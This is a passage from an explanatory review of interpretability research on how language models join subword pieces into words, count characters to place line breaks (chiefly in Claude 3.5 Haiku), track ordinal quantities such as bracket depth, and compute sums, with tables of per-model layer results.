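To find the components that do the joining, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching. For instance, they copied what the attention part of layer 1 (the second layer, 6% of the way through the stack) wrote at "or" from the run on "po"+"or" into the run on "err"+"or", and measured how similar the result was to the vector for the whole word "poor". Without the patch, the average similarity over all same-ending pairs was about 0.43, while the successful splits reached about 0.95. The patch closed 53% of this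 gap, which gives a similarity of about

$$0.43 + 0.53 \times (0.95 - 0.43) \approx 0.71$$

No other single component had as large an effect in these pairs. The patch also raised the share of top predictions that matched those after the whole word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful splits. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word raised the share only to 3.9%.

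Attention brings in information from the previous token in any text, so the effect might have little to do with joining words. To check, Busigin and Pinter tried the same patch on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". By a measure that works for both cases, the patch closed 51% of the gap for split words and 6% for the two-word sequences.

In same-beginning pairs, the attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, as expected given that the attention outputs in the two runs were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Patching the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. This patch also carries over the identity of the last piece, which could explain part of the effect. But layer 0's MLP output depends on the last piece too, and only the layer 1 patch produced much of the word. Together, the two sets of pairs are good evidence that attention brings information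 about the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

Most of the attention step depends on three heads, 24, 27 and 28. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap in same-ending pairs, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the sum of those two effects, so they seem to work jointly. Almost all the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece, and replacing the queries, keys or attention weights made hardly any difference. The heads therefore attend to much the same place in both runs but copy different content.

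The vectors that the three heads write are only slightly similar to the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Even so, this similarity predicts moderately well whether the join will succeed (a rank correlation of 0.52).

The first layer also matters, although patching it in same-ending pairs had no effect. Zeroing the MLP output of the second layer (layer 1) at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing the first layer's MLP output there lowered it by about as much. So the first layer seems to prepare the vectors that the second layer combines.

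### Longer words

Busigin and Pinter also split words into up to six pieces and varied only the first piece, as in "ant"+"ic"+"ipa"+"tion" and "part"+"ic"+"ipa"+"tion". They patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where patching closed at least 80% of the gap. By that layer, most of the information needed for the word has reached the last piece.

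Two-piece words passed this mark at layer 2 (9% of the way through the model), three- and four-piece words at layer 5 (19%), and six-piece words at layer 6 (22%). Going from two pieces to three adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one. Busigin and Pinter give 19% for six-piece words because they divide 6 by 32, but the numbering starts at zero, so layer 6 is the seventh layer.

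The distance between pieces matters as well as their number. When only the middle piece of a three-piece word differed, the model passed the 80% mark at layer 3 instead of layer 5. Information about the first piece seems to take longer because some of it travels through the pieces in between.

To test this, Busigin and Pinter took a successful five-piece run and replaced the vector at one middle piece with the one from the failed run. The token there is the same in both runs, so any damage must come from what its vector holds about the first piece. Each middle piece mattered for only two or three layers, and that period started about one layer later with each successive piece, as you'd expect if each piece passes information about the first piece to the next.

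The relays are partly redundant. Replacing the vectors at all the middle pieces at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In the five-piece words, the combined effect was 1.6 times the sum of the effects of replacing each vector separately.

### Position encoding and depth

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests in twelve models from eight families and found the same two steps in all of them, but the number of layers varied. They put it at 1 to 5 in models with RoPE and 5 to 10 in models with learned absolute position vectors. The table gives the layer, counting from zero, at which each model passed the 80% mark, with its relative depth in brackets.

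| Model | Position encoding | Layers in total | Two-piece words | Four-piece words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 (7%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 32 | 2 (9%) | 5 (19%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 26 | 2 (12%) | 5 (23%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 3 (13%) | 6 (22%) |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE | 24 | 3 (17%) | 6 (29%) |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 16 | 3 (25%) | 6 (44%) |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 (20%) | 17 (60%) |
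| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 (25%) | 11 (50%) |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 7 (22%) | 15 (44%) |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 (17%) | 17 (38%) |
| OPT 1.3B | learned | 24 | 7 (33%) | 11 (50%) |
| OPT 6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 (34%) | 14 (47%) |

BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score by an amount that grows with the distance between tokens. ALiBi encodes relative position, as RoPE does, but BLOOM's speed at joining word pieces falls between the two groups for two-piece words and matches the slowest model for four-piece words.

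The two groups separate cleanly by layer number, counted from the bottom, but overlap in relative depth. Pythia 1B joins two-piece words 25% of the way through its layers, later than GPT-2 XL at 17%. The three Pythia models all do this by layer 3, although one has twice as many layers as another. For joining word pieces, layer number is therefore a better guide than relative depth. Csordás and colleagues found the opposite when they matched whole layers between two Qwen models.

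Model size, width, training data and tokenizer don't separate the groups. GPT-J passes the 80% mark at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5, although they share a tokenizer and a training set. But GPT-J is also more than four times as large as GPT-Neo, and all five models with learned positions date from 2019 to 2022. With only twelve models, some other design choice that coincides with position encoding could explain the difference. The gap that the 80% refers to also varies between models, because Busigin and Pinter accepted GPT-Neo pairs that differed by as little as 0.05 in canonicity, while Llama 2 pairs had to differ by at least 0.30.

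They suggest the split arises because a head with relative positions can attend precisely to the previous token in one step, whereas a model with learned positions must first use absolute positions to calculate distances, which takes several layers. They haven't tested this explanation.

This explanation has some indirect support. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which Gemma 7B used the fast-turning pairs in RoPE to build reliable positional heads. But the explanation doesn't easily fit Kamoda and colleagues' results, because the smallest GPT-2 uses learned position embeddings instead of RoPE, and its first layer still favours nearby tokens.

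*CRoPE* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile them. It argues that when a model adds position vectors to embeddings, a single attention layer can't adjust how far back it attends based on the current token, whereas RoPE makes this easy. Joining pieces may require this, since "iens" should attend to the token before it much more than "the" should. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would test this directly.

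GPT-2 collapsed when Lad and colleagues deleted its first layer. The collapse is very unlikely to have come from losing finished words, because the two GPT-2 models in this comparison had closed only 2% of the gap after layer 1. The model may still have lost something it needed for joining word pieces later.

### Does the MLP look the word up?

Kaplan and colleagues propose that the model has an inner lexicon larger than its tokenizer's vocabulary, and that the MLPs retrieve a word from it once attention has gathered the word's pieces. To test this, they split words into pieces, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word. The share of words they could identify with the lens at the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

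That test is somewhat circular, because it removes the vectors that look like the word and then checks whether the word is still visible. In a more convincing test, Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals. Its accuracy was 88%, which fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name.

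Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word continuously instead. They multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$, then declined, with no threshold or step. They conclude that this rules out a discrete lookup.

A threshold or step would be surprising under either account, though, because the experiment scales the MLP's output. Even if the MLP retrieved a stored vector all-or-nothing, adding 10% more of that vector would change the stream only slightly. A stronger test would gradually change the MLP's input, for example by fading from "po" to "err", and check whether the output jumps from one word to the other.

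The two positions are also closer than the words "retrieve" and "compose" suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and that a word may be stored in more than one layer. In the usual description of an MLP as a memory, a stronger match adds more of the stored vector, so retrieval is continuous too. Some storage also seems unavoidable because, as Feucht and colleagues point out, a model couldn't work out what "patrolling" means from "pat" and "rolling" unless it had learned that combination.

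The answer may also differ between models. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) fed six models the two halves of a word separately and added the resulting vectors. They then checked whether a single rotation, fitted on other words, would turn the sum into the vector for the whole word. This worked well at all depths in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, and in the early layers of Falcon and Qwen 2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1 it worked only moderately, and only at the embedding layer, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign of non-linear composition or memorization. But when the models received both halves together, the sum worked well in Llama's middle layers too.

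### What later layers lose when a join fails

Both "ad"+"vanced" and "advance"+"d" spell "advanced", but Llama 2 7B handles them differently. After "ad"+"vanced", it predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the whole word. After "advance"+"d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, after "show"+"n", its top prediction is "ights", which would make "nights". Surprisingly, the splits that fail here are the ones that follow English grammar.

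Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether later layers depend on the joined word. They gave three instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions with every character as a separate token. They then removed the direction in the stream that corresponds to each word, from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers, and much less when it started later. Some of that difference is to be expected, because starting later means intervening in fewer layers.

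In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues stopped characters of the same word from attending to one another in the first five layers of each model (12% to 18% of its layers). This made words harder to recover at later layers in all three models.

Gemma 2 9B recovered most words in its early layers, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered only about a quarter of them there and most of the rest in its middle and late layers. That early quarter mattered far more than the rest for answering the questions. Spelling out the text lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of school science questions by 36 percentage points, compared with about 4 for Gemma and 2 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

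Models can keep most of their performance when words are split in unusual ways. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split English prompts at random and tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73%. Unusual splits even improved performance on some tasks that depend on spelling, such as counting letters.

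Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, did much worse and wrote garbled text such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues think both kinds of model can interpret the text but process it as misspelled, and that base models then imitate the misspellings. Low canonicity for a single word therefore reliably predicts trouble only for what comes right after it. Over a whole question, the surrounding words can often make up for it.

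### Predicting success from the early layers

If the join happens early, its outcome should be readable early as well. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a very simple probe. They took the splits with the highest and lowest fifth of canonicity values, averaged the residual stream at the last piece for each group, and used the difference as a direction:

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

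The further a new split's vector lies along $\hat d$, the more likely the join is to succeed. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, 9% of the way through the model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on words in isolation. A probe trained and tested on words inside Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. With shuffled labels, the score fell to between 0.49 and 0.52.

The direction found on isolated words also worked on new words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. It worked less well in deeper layers, probably because the residual stream at the last piece contains more information from the surrounding context there. Across the twelve models, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

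These scores are somewhat inflated because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify. They kept splits of the same word from appearing in both the training and test data, but different words with the same last piece could appear in both. The probe may therefore have partly learned which endings, such as a lone "d", tend to fail. It could still be useful for the applications they suggest, which are flagging a failed join before the model finishes its answer and comparing tokenizers without running full benchmarks.

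### Beyond English and single-token words

The method only works for words that also exist as single tokens, since it needs a whole-word vector for comparison. A tokenizer would normally leave these words whole. Joining matters most for the words it does split, such as technical terms and unusual names. Kaplan and colleagues' copying test shows that models often join these too, but nobody has shown that they use the same two steps. Canonicity could also miss some successes, because a model might represent a split word differently from the whole one and still use it correctly.

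Busigin and Pinter used only English. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the copying test to other languages and found that models often build a word in stages. For the name "Layla", split into "L", "ay" and "la", "Lay" appeared at the second piece in the first layer, and the full name appeared at the last piece by the fifth layer. They saw similar merging in several languages, including Gujarati, and used the merged vectors to add new tokens to a model's vocabulary. The new tokens could save a lot of computation, because the tokenizer of Qwen3, their main model family, needs about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia as for the same text in English.

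Models tolerate unusual splits better in some languages than in others. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) split prompts into tokens at random in 27 languages. Average performance fell by 24% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Qwen3 8B and 10% in Gemma 3 12B, and it tended to fall more in languages whose words normally take more tokens. Measurements on English words may therefore underestimate how many layers models need to join word pieces in languages such as Hindi, where words are routinely split into many more pieces.

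## Keeping count of position in a line of text

A model has to predict line breaks to do well on source code, emails and other text with a fixed line width. Joining word pieces helps it identify a word but doesn't give the word's position in the line. Tokens aren't labeled with their length in characters, and nothing marks the maximum line width. The position encodings described earlier don't directly help, because they measure position in tokens rather than characters.

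*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. It traces the computation from the embedding matrix almost to the output, and shows in unusual detail how a late decision depends on early layers.

### A word that doesn't fit

The main example is a text with lines of up to 50 characters. The unfinished last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long, so 8 remain. The next word should be "aluminum", but " aluminum." needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the prompt has atomic number 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model should write it.

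The model has to infer the width of 50 from the earlier lines, because the prompt doesn't state it. Each line break shows that the last word fitted and the next one didn't. Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on prose rewrapped to widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

The researchers found the mechanism using a sparse feature dictionary with ten million features and an attribution graph, which traces how the features active on one prompt strengthen or weaken one another. They had first tried using only probes and patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they didn't expect the model to represent the line width only at newline tokens.

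### Counting in the first two layers

The count starts from the lengths of individual tokens, which the embedding matrix already contains. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all one-character tokens, all two-character tokens and so on up to 14 characters, the averages lay in order around a rough circle. The layers therefore only need to add the lengths up.

An attention head cannot easily add up token lengths, because its attention weights always sum to one. If it attends evenly to every token in the line, it produces their average length rather than their total. The heads in layer 0, the first layer, get around this by using the last newline as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline. As the line grows, the head shifts its attention to the most recent tokens, so the share left on the newline indicates roughly how far away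 the newline is.

Each head then turns this share into characters by assuming that a token has an average length, $\mu$, of about 4. Suppose that a head attends only to the newline for the first $s$ tokens and can spread its attention over at most $r$ tokens after that. If $a$ is the share of attention on the newline, its estimate is roughly

$$\mu\,\big(s + (1-a)\,r\big)$$

plus a correction if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. For one head that Gurnee and colleagues describe in detail, $s$ is about 4 and $r$ is up to about 8. Its estimate therefore starts at about 16 characters and rises to about 48 once the newline is out of reach. Other heads make the shift earlier or later, so each is most informative about a different stretch of the line.

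In the aluminum example, if the tokenizer splits the 42 characters into nine tokens, an estimate of four characters per token gives only 36. The correction has to add the other six, which come from tokens that are longer than average.

The combined output of five heads in layer 0 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, meaning that it explains 93% of the variation in the count. Heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure, but they can also read the estimate that layer 0 wrote into the residual stream. Using eleven heads across both layers raises $R^2$ to 0.97, so layer 1 removes more than half of the remaining error variance. Anthropic hasn't published how many layers Haiku has, but in any model with at least ten, the first two layers fall within the first fifth.

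### Why the count is a curve

A linear probe predicts the character count from the vector after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This result would fit a count stored along a single direction, with each extra character moving the vector a little further, but the probe would also do well if the count followed a curve that mostly heads one way.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation, and within them the 150 averages formed one continuous, twisting curve. The feature dictionary divides this curve into overlapping ranges of counts. Ten features each respond to one range, and usually two are active at once. At the word "called", for example, the features for roughly 35–55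 and 45–65 characters are both active.

One advantage of a curve is that attention heads can use it to compare two counts. If the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ were positions on number lines, a head's score, which is a dot product, would grow with $i \times k$. A count of 42 would then score higher with a width of 80 than with a width of 50, even though 38 characters would remain instead of 8. A threshold on the score therefore could not be used to detect when 8 characters remain.

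Now suppose that both numbers are angles on a circle, $\omega i$ and $\omega k$. The head's weights can rotate one of them by a fixed angle $\omega\varepsilon$, and the score becomes

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The score is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. With $\varepsilon = 8$, it peaks at character 42 for a width of 50 and at character 72 for a width of 80. RoPE depends on the same property of rotations, but applies it to token positions.

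A curve also keeps neighbouring counts apart. On a number line, 150 distinguishable counts would need some very long vectors, and each layer rescales its input before using it, which removes much of the difference in length. A plain circle avoids long vectors, but 150 counts spread around it would be only 2.4 degrees apart. With six dimensions, the curve can bend more sharply and separate neighbours better, but it also passes fairly close to itself at certain distances, which causes some interference. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

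The curve could partly be a by-product of patterns in the text, so these advantages don't prove that the model learned it because it was useful. *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* explains similar shapes this way. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them, and the paper proves that this kind of regularity shapes the geometry of word embeddings.

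There is some evidence that the curve representing character counts is more closely linked to usefulness. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks and found that the curve appeared at the same time as accurate line breaking. Removing the count's directions had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

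### From the count to the line break

The model also needs the line width. At each newline, Haiku has features for the length of the line that just ended. It seems to compute this length much as it computes the current count, using a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

About a third of the way through the model's layers, features appear that respond when the end of the line is near. The attention heads that supply them, called boundary heads, use the rotation described above to compare the count at the current token with the width stored at the last newline. When the current count is slightly below the width, a boundary head attends strongly to the newline.

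One boundary head isn't enough to determine the distance, because its output can be nearly the same at two different distances. The first of the three heads that Gurnee and colleagues analyse gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The outputs of the other two change most over other ranges, and the sum of all three outputs distinguishes all the distances in the relevant range. In the example, the estimate would be 8 characters remaining.

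The model can't yet predict whether the line will break, because whether 8 characters are enough depends on the next word. It first has to identify element 13 as aluminum, which involves very different computations from counting. "Break predictor" features combine the two results only in late layers. In the aluminum example, the most influential of these features takes its main inputs from a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary. This break predictor makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

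At about 90% depth, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. When the two are plotted against each other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues took such a boundary from average activations and applied it to real text, where it predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors arise because Haiku expected a different next word from the one in the text.

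### How an early mistake reaches the output

Two interventions show that Haiku uses the early count. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main directions of the count curve at a single early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

In the second experiment, they changed the count without changing the text. They subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count, $c$:

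$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average vector over all tokens with count $c$. The intervention covered three adjacent early layers and the last two tokens of the prompt. For example, a count of 30 would leave room for 20 characters, so "aluminum" would fit. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vector was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

This is the clearest evidence that the final decision depends on the early count. Later layers could in principle have recounted from the earlier tokens, which were still available, but they didn't correct the error well enough to restore the original prediction. A similar substitution in a later layer, in the estimate of characters remaining, also changed the line break.

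Underestimating the count by just two characters would make " aluminum." seem to fit, because it is two characters too long. After layer 1, a probe trained to choose among the 150 possible counts has a typical error of five characters. The model's own estimate may be better than the probe's, and the count becomes more precise over the next two layers. But an estimate as rough as the probe's would often give the wrong answer near the end of a line.

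Gurnee and colleagues also found that some ordinary text disrupts the mechanism. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@". In git diffs, which list changes to a file, "@@" marks a place where it makes sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths, these heads divided their attention and newline prediction got worse. Since the heads attend from newlines, the error may be in the measured length of earlier lines rather than in the count for the current one.

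They compared 180 two-character insertions. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79 and left it as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of those were code symbols or delimiters such as ">>" and "}}". Insertions that drew more attention away from the counting heads' usual targets tended to lower the probability more. This is only a correlation, but it fits the substitution experiment. "@@" also misled the model when the prompt asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

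### Do other models count in the same way?

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the mechanism in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents into 150-character lines and tested whether models predicted the line breaks. Gemma 2 models got 71% to 78% right, Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters got 61% to 68%, and GPT-2 models got 12% to 20%.

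Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia 410M reached 64% while GPT-2 XL, almost four times as large, reached 20%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data, because a model needs to have read enough text with fixed-width lines. GPT-2 uses learned position vectors while Pythia uses RoPE, which could also explain the difference.

They then trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the number of characters since the last newline. For each model, the table shows the layer whose probe did best and that layer's relative depth, assuming layer numbering starts at zero.

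| Model | Layers in total | Best layer | Relative depth | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 5 | 17% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 5 | 19% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 11 | 29% | 0.87 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 6 | 29% | 0.72 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3 | 33% | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 18 | 56% | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 6 | 58% | 0.36 |

No model's best layer is among its first two, and only two models have their best layer in the first fifth of the stack. This conflicts only partly with the Haiku study. The best layer is where the count is easiest to read, and the model may first compute it earlier. In Haiku too, the count gets sharper after layer 1. The open models' lower scores are harder to reconcile with that study, because none of them, even at its best layer, matches Haiku's score of 0.985 after layer 1. Haiku may count better. Gurnee and colleagues also mixed many line widths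 in their test texts, while Sinii and Balagansky used only one.

Gemma 3 4B is a reason to be cautious about probes. Every Gemma 3 model tested predicted at least 64% of line breaks correctly, yet the probe explains only half of the variation in this model's count. The model may store the count in a form that a linear probe doesn't capture well, or it may rely on something other than a count to predict line breaks.

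Sinii and Balagansky showed only that the count is readable, because they didn't intervene on it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on the count in Llama 3.1 8B. They too found it easiest to read at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. When they removed the three main directions of the count curve there, the average line-break error on 150-character lines rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

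They also removed a different set of three directions, which their trained probes used to read the count. This had little effect for widths up to 150. The best directions for reading a count can therefore differ from those the model most depends on.

The shape of the curve is less certain than its existence. In most of the open models, three directions captured at least 94% of the variation, whereas six were needed to capture 95% in Haiku. In Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, the curve resembles a helix (a corkscrew shape) that makes one turn in about 155 characters. That length probably reflects the range of counts the researchers chose, because it is unlikely that three separately trained models would all match the test's 150-character lines so closely by coincidence. Todd and colleagues found that, in Llama, an ideal helix explained 69% of the variation in its three dimensions for counts up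 to 150, but only 18% for counts up to 300.

Todd and colleagues then tested whether a cleaner count would produce better line breaks. They trained a small set of extra weights in layers 0 to 5, the first 19% of the stack, to move the count closer to an ideal helix. The average error over all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, even though the training did not reward correct line breaks. Training the same layers directly on the text reduced the error to 4.6 characters.

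Two controls weaken this evidence for the helix. Copying just the improved helix back into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, while copying the whole layer-5 vector gave the full benefit, so the training must have improved something outside the three dimensions it targeted. Training towards a helix in three random directions still reduced the error to 10.6. The experiment shows that better early representations can lead to better line breaks, but not that later layers need the helix itself.

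The comparison step has better support across models. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using requests such as one for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The researchers copied activations at the token "-word" from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence. This made the model ready to end its sentence early when they copied from layers 4 to 18 (about 6% to 24% of the way through the stack), but had hardly any effect after that. Something at layer 18 must therefore read the target length and pass it on.

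They found three heads there that each respond most strongly at a different distance from the target, as Haiku's boundary heads do. The heads also work without an explicit target. If a prompt lists several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length at the closing delimiters. Replacing the activations there with ones from shorter strings made the model predict an earlier end to the next string. In these heads, the current position and the target length lie on matching curves, as in Haiku. Two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, but the model and the tasks are different, so the comparison is probably not specific to line breaks.

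### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

If curves are a general way to represent ordered quantities, they should also appear for quantities other than length. Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for them in three open models in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. The quantities they tested were how deeply a token is nested in brackets, how far a line of Python code is indented, a token's row and column in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. The table gives the best probe score on new examples, with the layer (counting from zero) and its relative depth. The scores are accuracies, except for magnitude, where they are $R^2$ values.

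| Quantity | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.538, layer 2 (12%) | 0.525, layer 6 (17%) | 0.573, layer 2 (8%) |
| Table column | 0.983, layer 12 (50%) | 0.996, layer 24 (60%) | 0.992, layer 16 (47%) |
| Indentation | 0.943, layer 12 (50%) | 0.947, layer 18 (45%) | 0.944, layer 24 (69%) |
| Table row | 0.746, layer 16 (65%) | 0.821, layer 22 (55%) | 0.803, layer 22 (64%) |
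| Numeric magnitude | 0.536, layer 16 (65%) | 0.549, layer 0 (2%) | 0.688, layer 2 (8%) |

Only bracket depth is most readable in the first fifth of the layers in all three models. Tables and indentation are most readable around the middle layers or later, so where a model counts characters isn't a good guide to where it tracks other kinds of position.

Bassi and Tomar conclude that the Haiku result only partly generalizes. For bracket depth and table columns, a single direction captured more than 90% of the variation between averages. Indentation and table rows mostly needed more directions, and magnitude needed four or five, with no clear order along them. They propose that a quantity has a simple representation when the current token alone is enough to determine it.

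That explanation doesn't fit their examples well. A closing bracket can occur at any depth, and the same vertical bar separates every column of a table, so the model has to use earlier tokens to work out the depth or column. The bracket result is also weak. The probes scored at least 99% on their training examples but only 53% to 57% on new ones, where guessing would give about 9%. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only the average for depth 0 was clearly different. The single direction may therefore show little more than whether a token is inside brackets.

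Treating one dominant direction as a replication is also problematic because a single direction suggests something close to a number line, while the count in Haiku curves through six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues did find similar curves for table rows and columns in Haiku, so the difference may come from the models or from how the two studies built their tables.

To check the directions they had found, Bassi and Tomar swapped the three main ones between tokens with different values. For indentation in Gemma 2 2B, this lowered probe accuracy from 0.93 to 0.43, while swapping random directions changed almost nothing. They acknowledge that the test measures the effect on a probe, not on what the model writes. Nobody has yet changed any of these quantities inside a model and shown that its output changes to match, as the line break moved when the count of 42 was changed.

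### The previous token and the current word

For most text, models need simpler information about position than a character count. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Models need this to join word pieces and copy repeated phrases. In GPT-2 Small, the sharpest such head is in layer 4, counting from zero, or 42% of the way through the stack. It gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined.

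The head in layer 4 relies on less precise heads in earlier layers. Their attention scores rise towards the most recent tokens but drop at the current one. Since heads can't attend to later tokens, the previous token gets the highest score. The layer 4 head reads the information these earlier heads add to the residual stream, and later layers depend on its output. In one test, GPT-2 assigned a 99% probability to "turtle" as the next word in a repeated phrase. Redirecting the layer 4 head's attention and doubling its output made "pirate" the top prediction, at 65%.

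A model may also track which word it is on, regardless of how many tokens the earlier words took. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, a write-up of a few hours of experiments, tested this in GPT-2 Small with prompts that ended in seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe on the residual stream after layer 3 (33% of the way through the stack) could often identify which of the seven words a token belonged to, even among tokens at the same absolute position. The probe did well on the first few words but much worse on later ones.

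The write-up suggests that heads count words from a nearby anchor such as a full stop or newline, which would make the count less precise further from the anchor. Haiku's layer-0 heads use newlines in this way, and its character-count features also cover wider ranges towards the end of long lines. The experiment didn't balance token positions across the seven words, so the probe could partly rely on token position. It also didn't test whether GPT-2 uses the word count.

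## Looking up sums and facts, and using the results

A model joins word pieces and counts characters mostly by combining information already in the text. To answer 36 + 59 or complete "The Colosseum is in", it also has to retrieve something it learned during training. The layer where this lookup happens matters because only later layers can use the result.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" without writing out any working. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation using attribution graphs, as in the line-break study, and found two parallel paths that combine near the end.

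One path gets the last digit exactly. At the "=" token, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Haiku has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits, and each lookup feature is one entry.

The other path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which in turn activates a feature for sums near 92. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

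The intermediate lookup features are necessary because of how an MLP works. Before it applies its threshold, a neuron that reads two numbers $a$ and $b$ can only add a contribution from each, $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

For a neuron to detect a sum of 5, both terms on the left must be positive. At least one term on the right is then positive too, so the neuron also responds to 1+3 or 2+4. But a neuron can respond to only one pair of digits, and a later MLP can combine all the pairs that have the same result. Looking up the last digit with MLPs therefore takes at least two layers after both numbers have reached "=".

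Lindsey and colleagues describe these steps by their order rather than by layer number. Both paths run at "=", so they can start only after attention has brought the numbers there, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers. The lookup and the size estimate happen in between, and nothing shows that either happens in the first fifth of the layers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found the same order in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models. Particular attention layers bring the numbers to the last position, and neurons in later MLPs work out the answer digit by digit.

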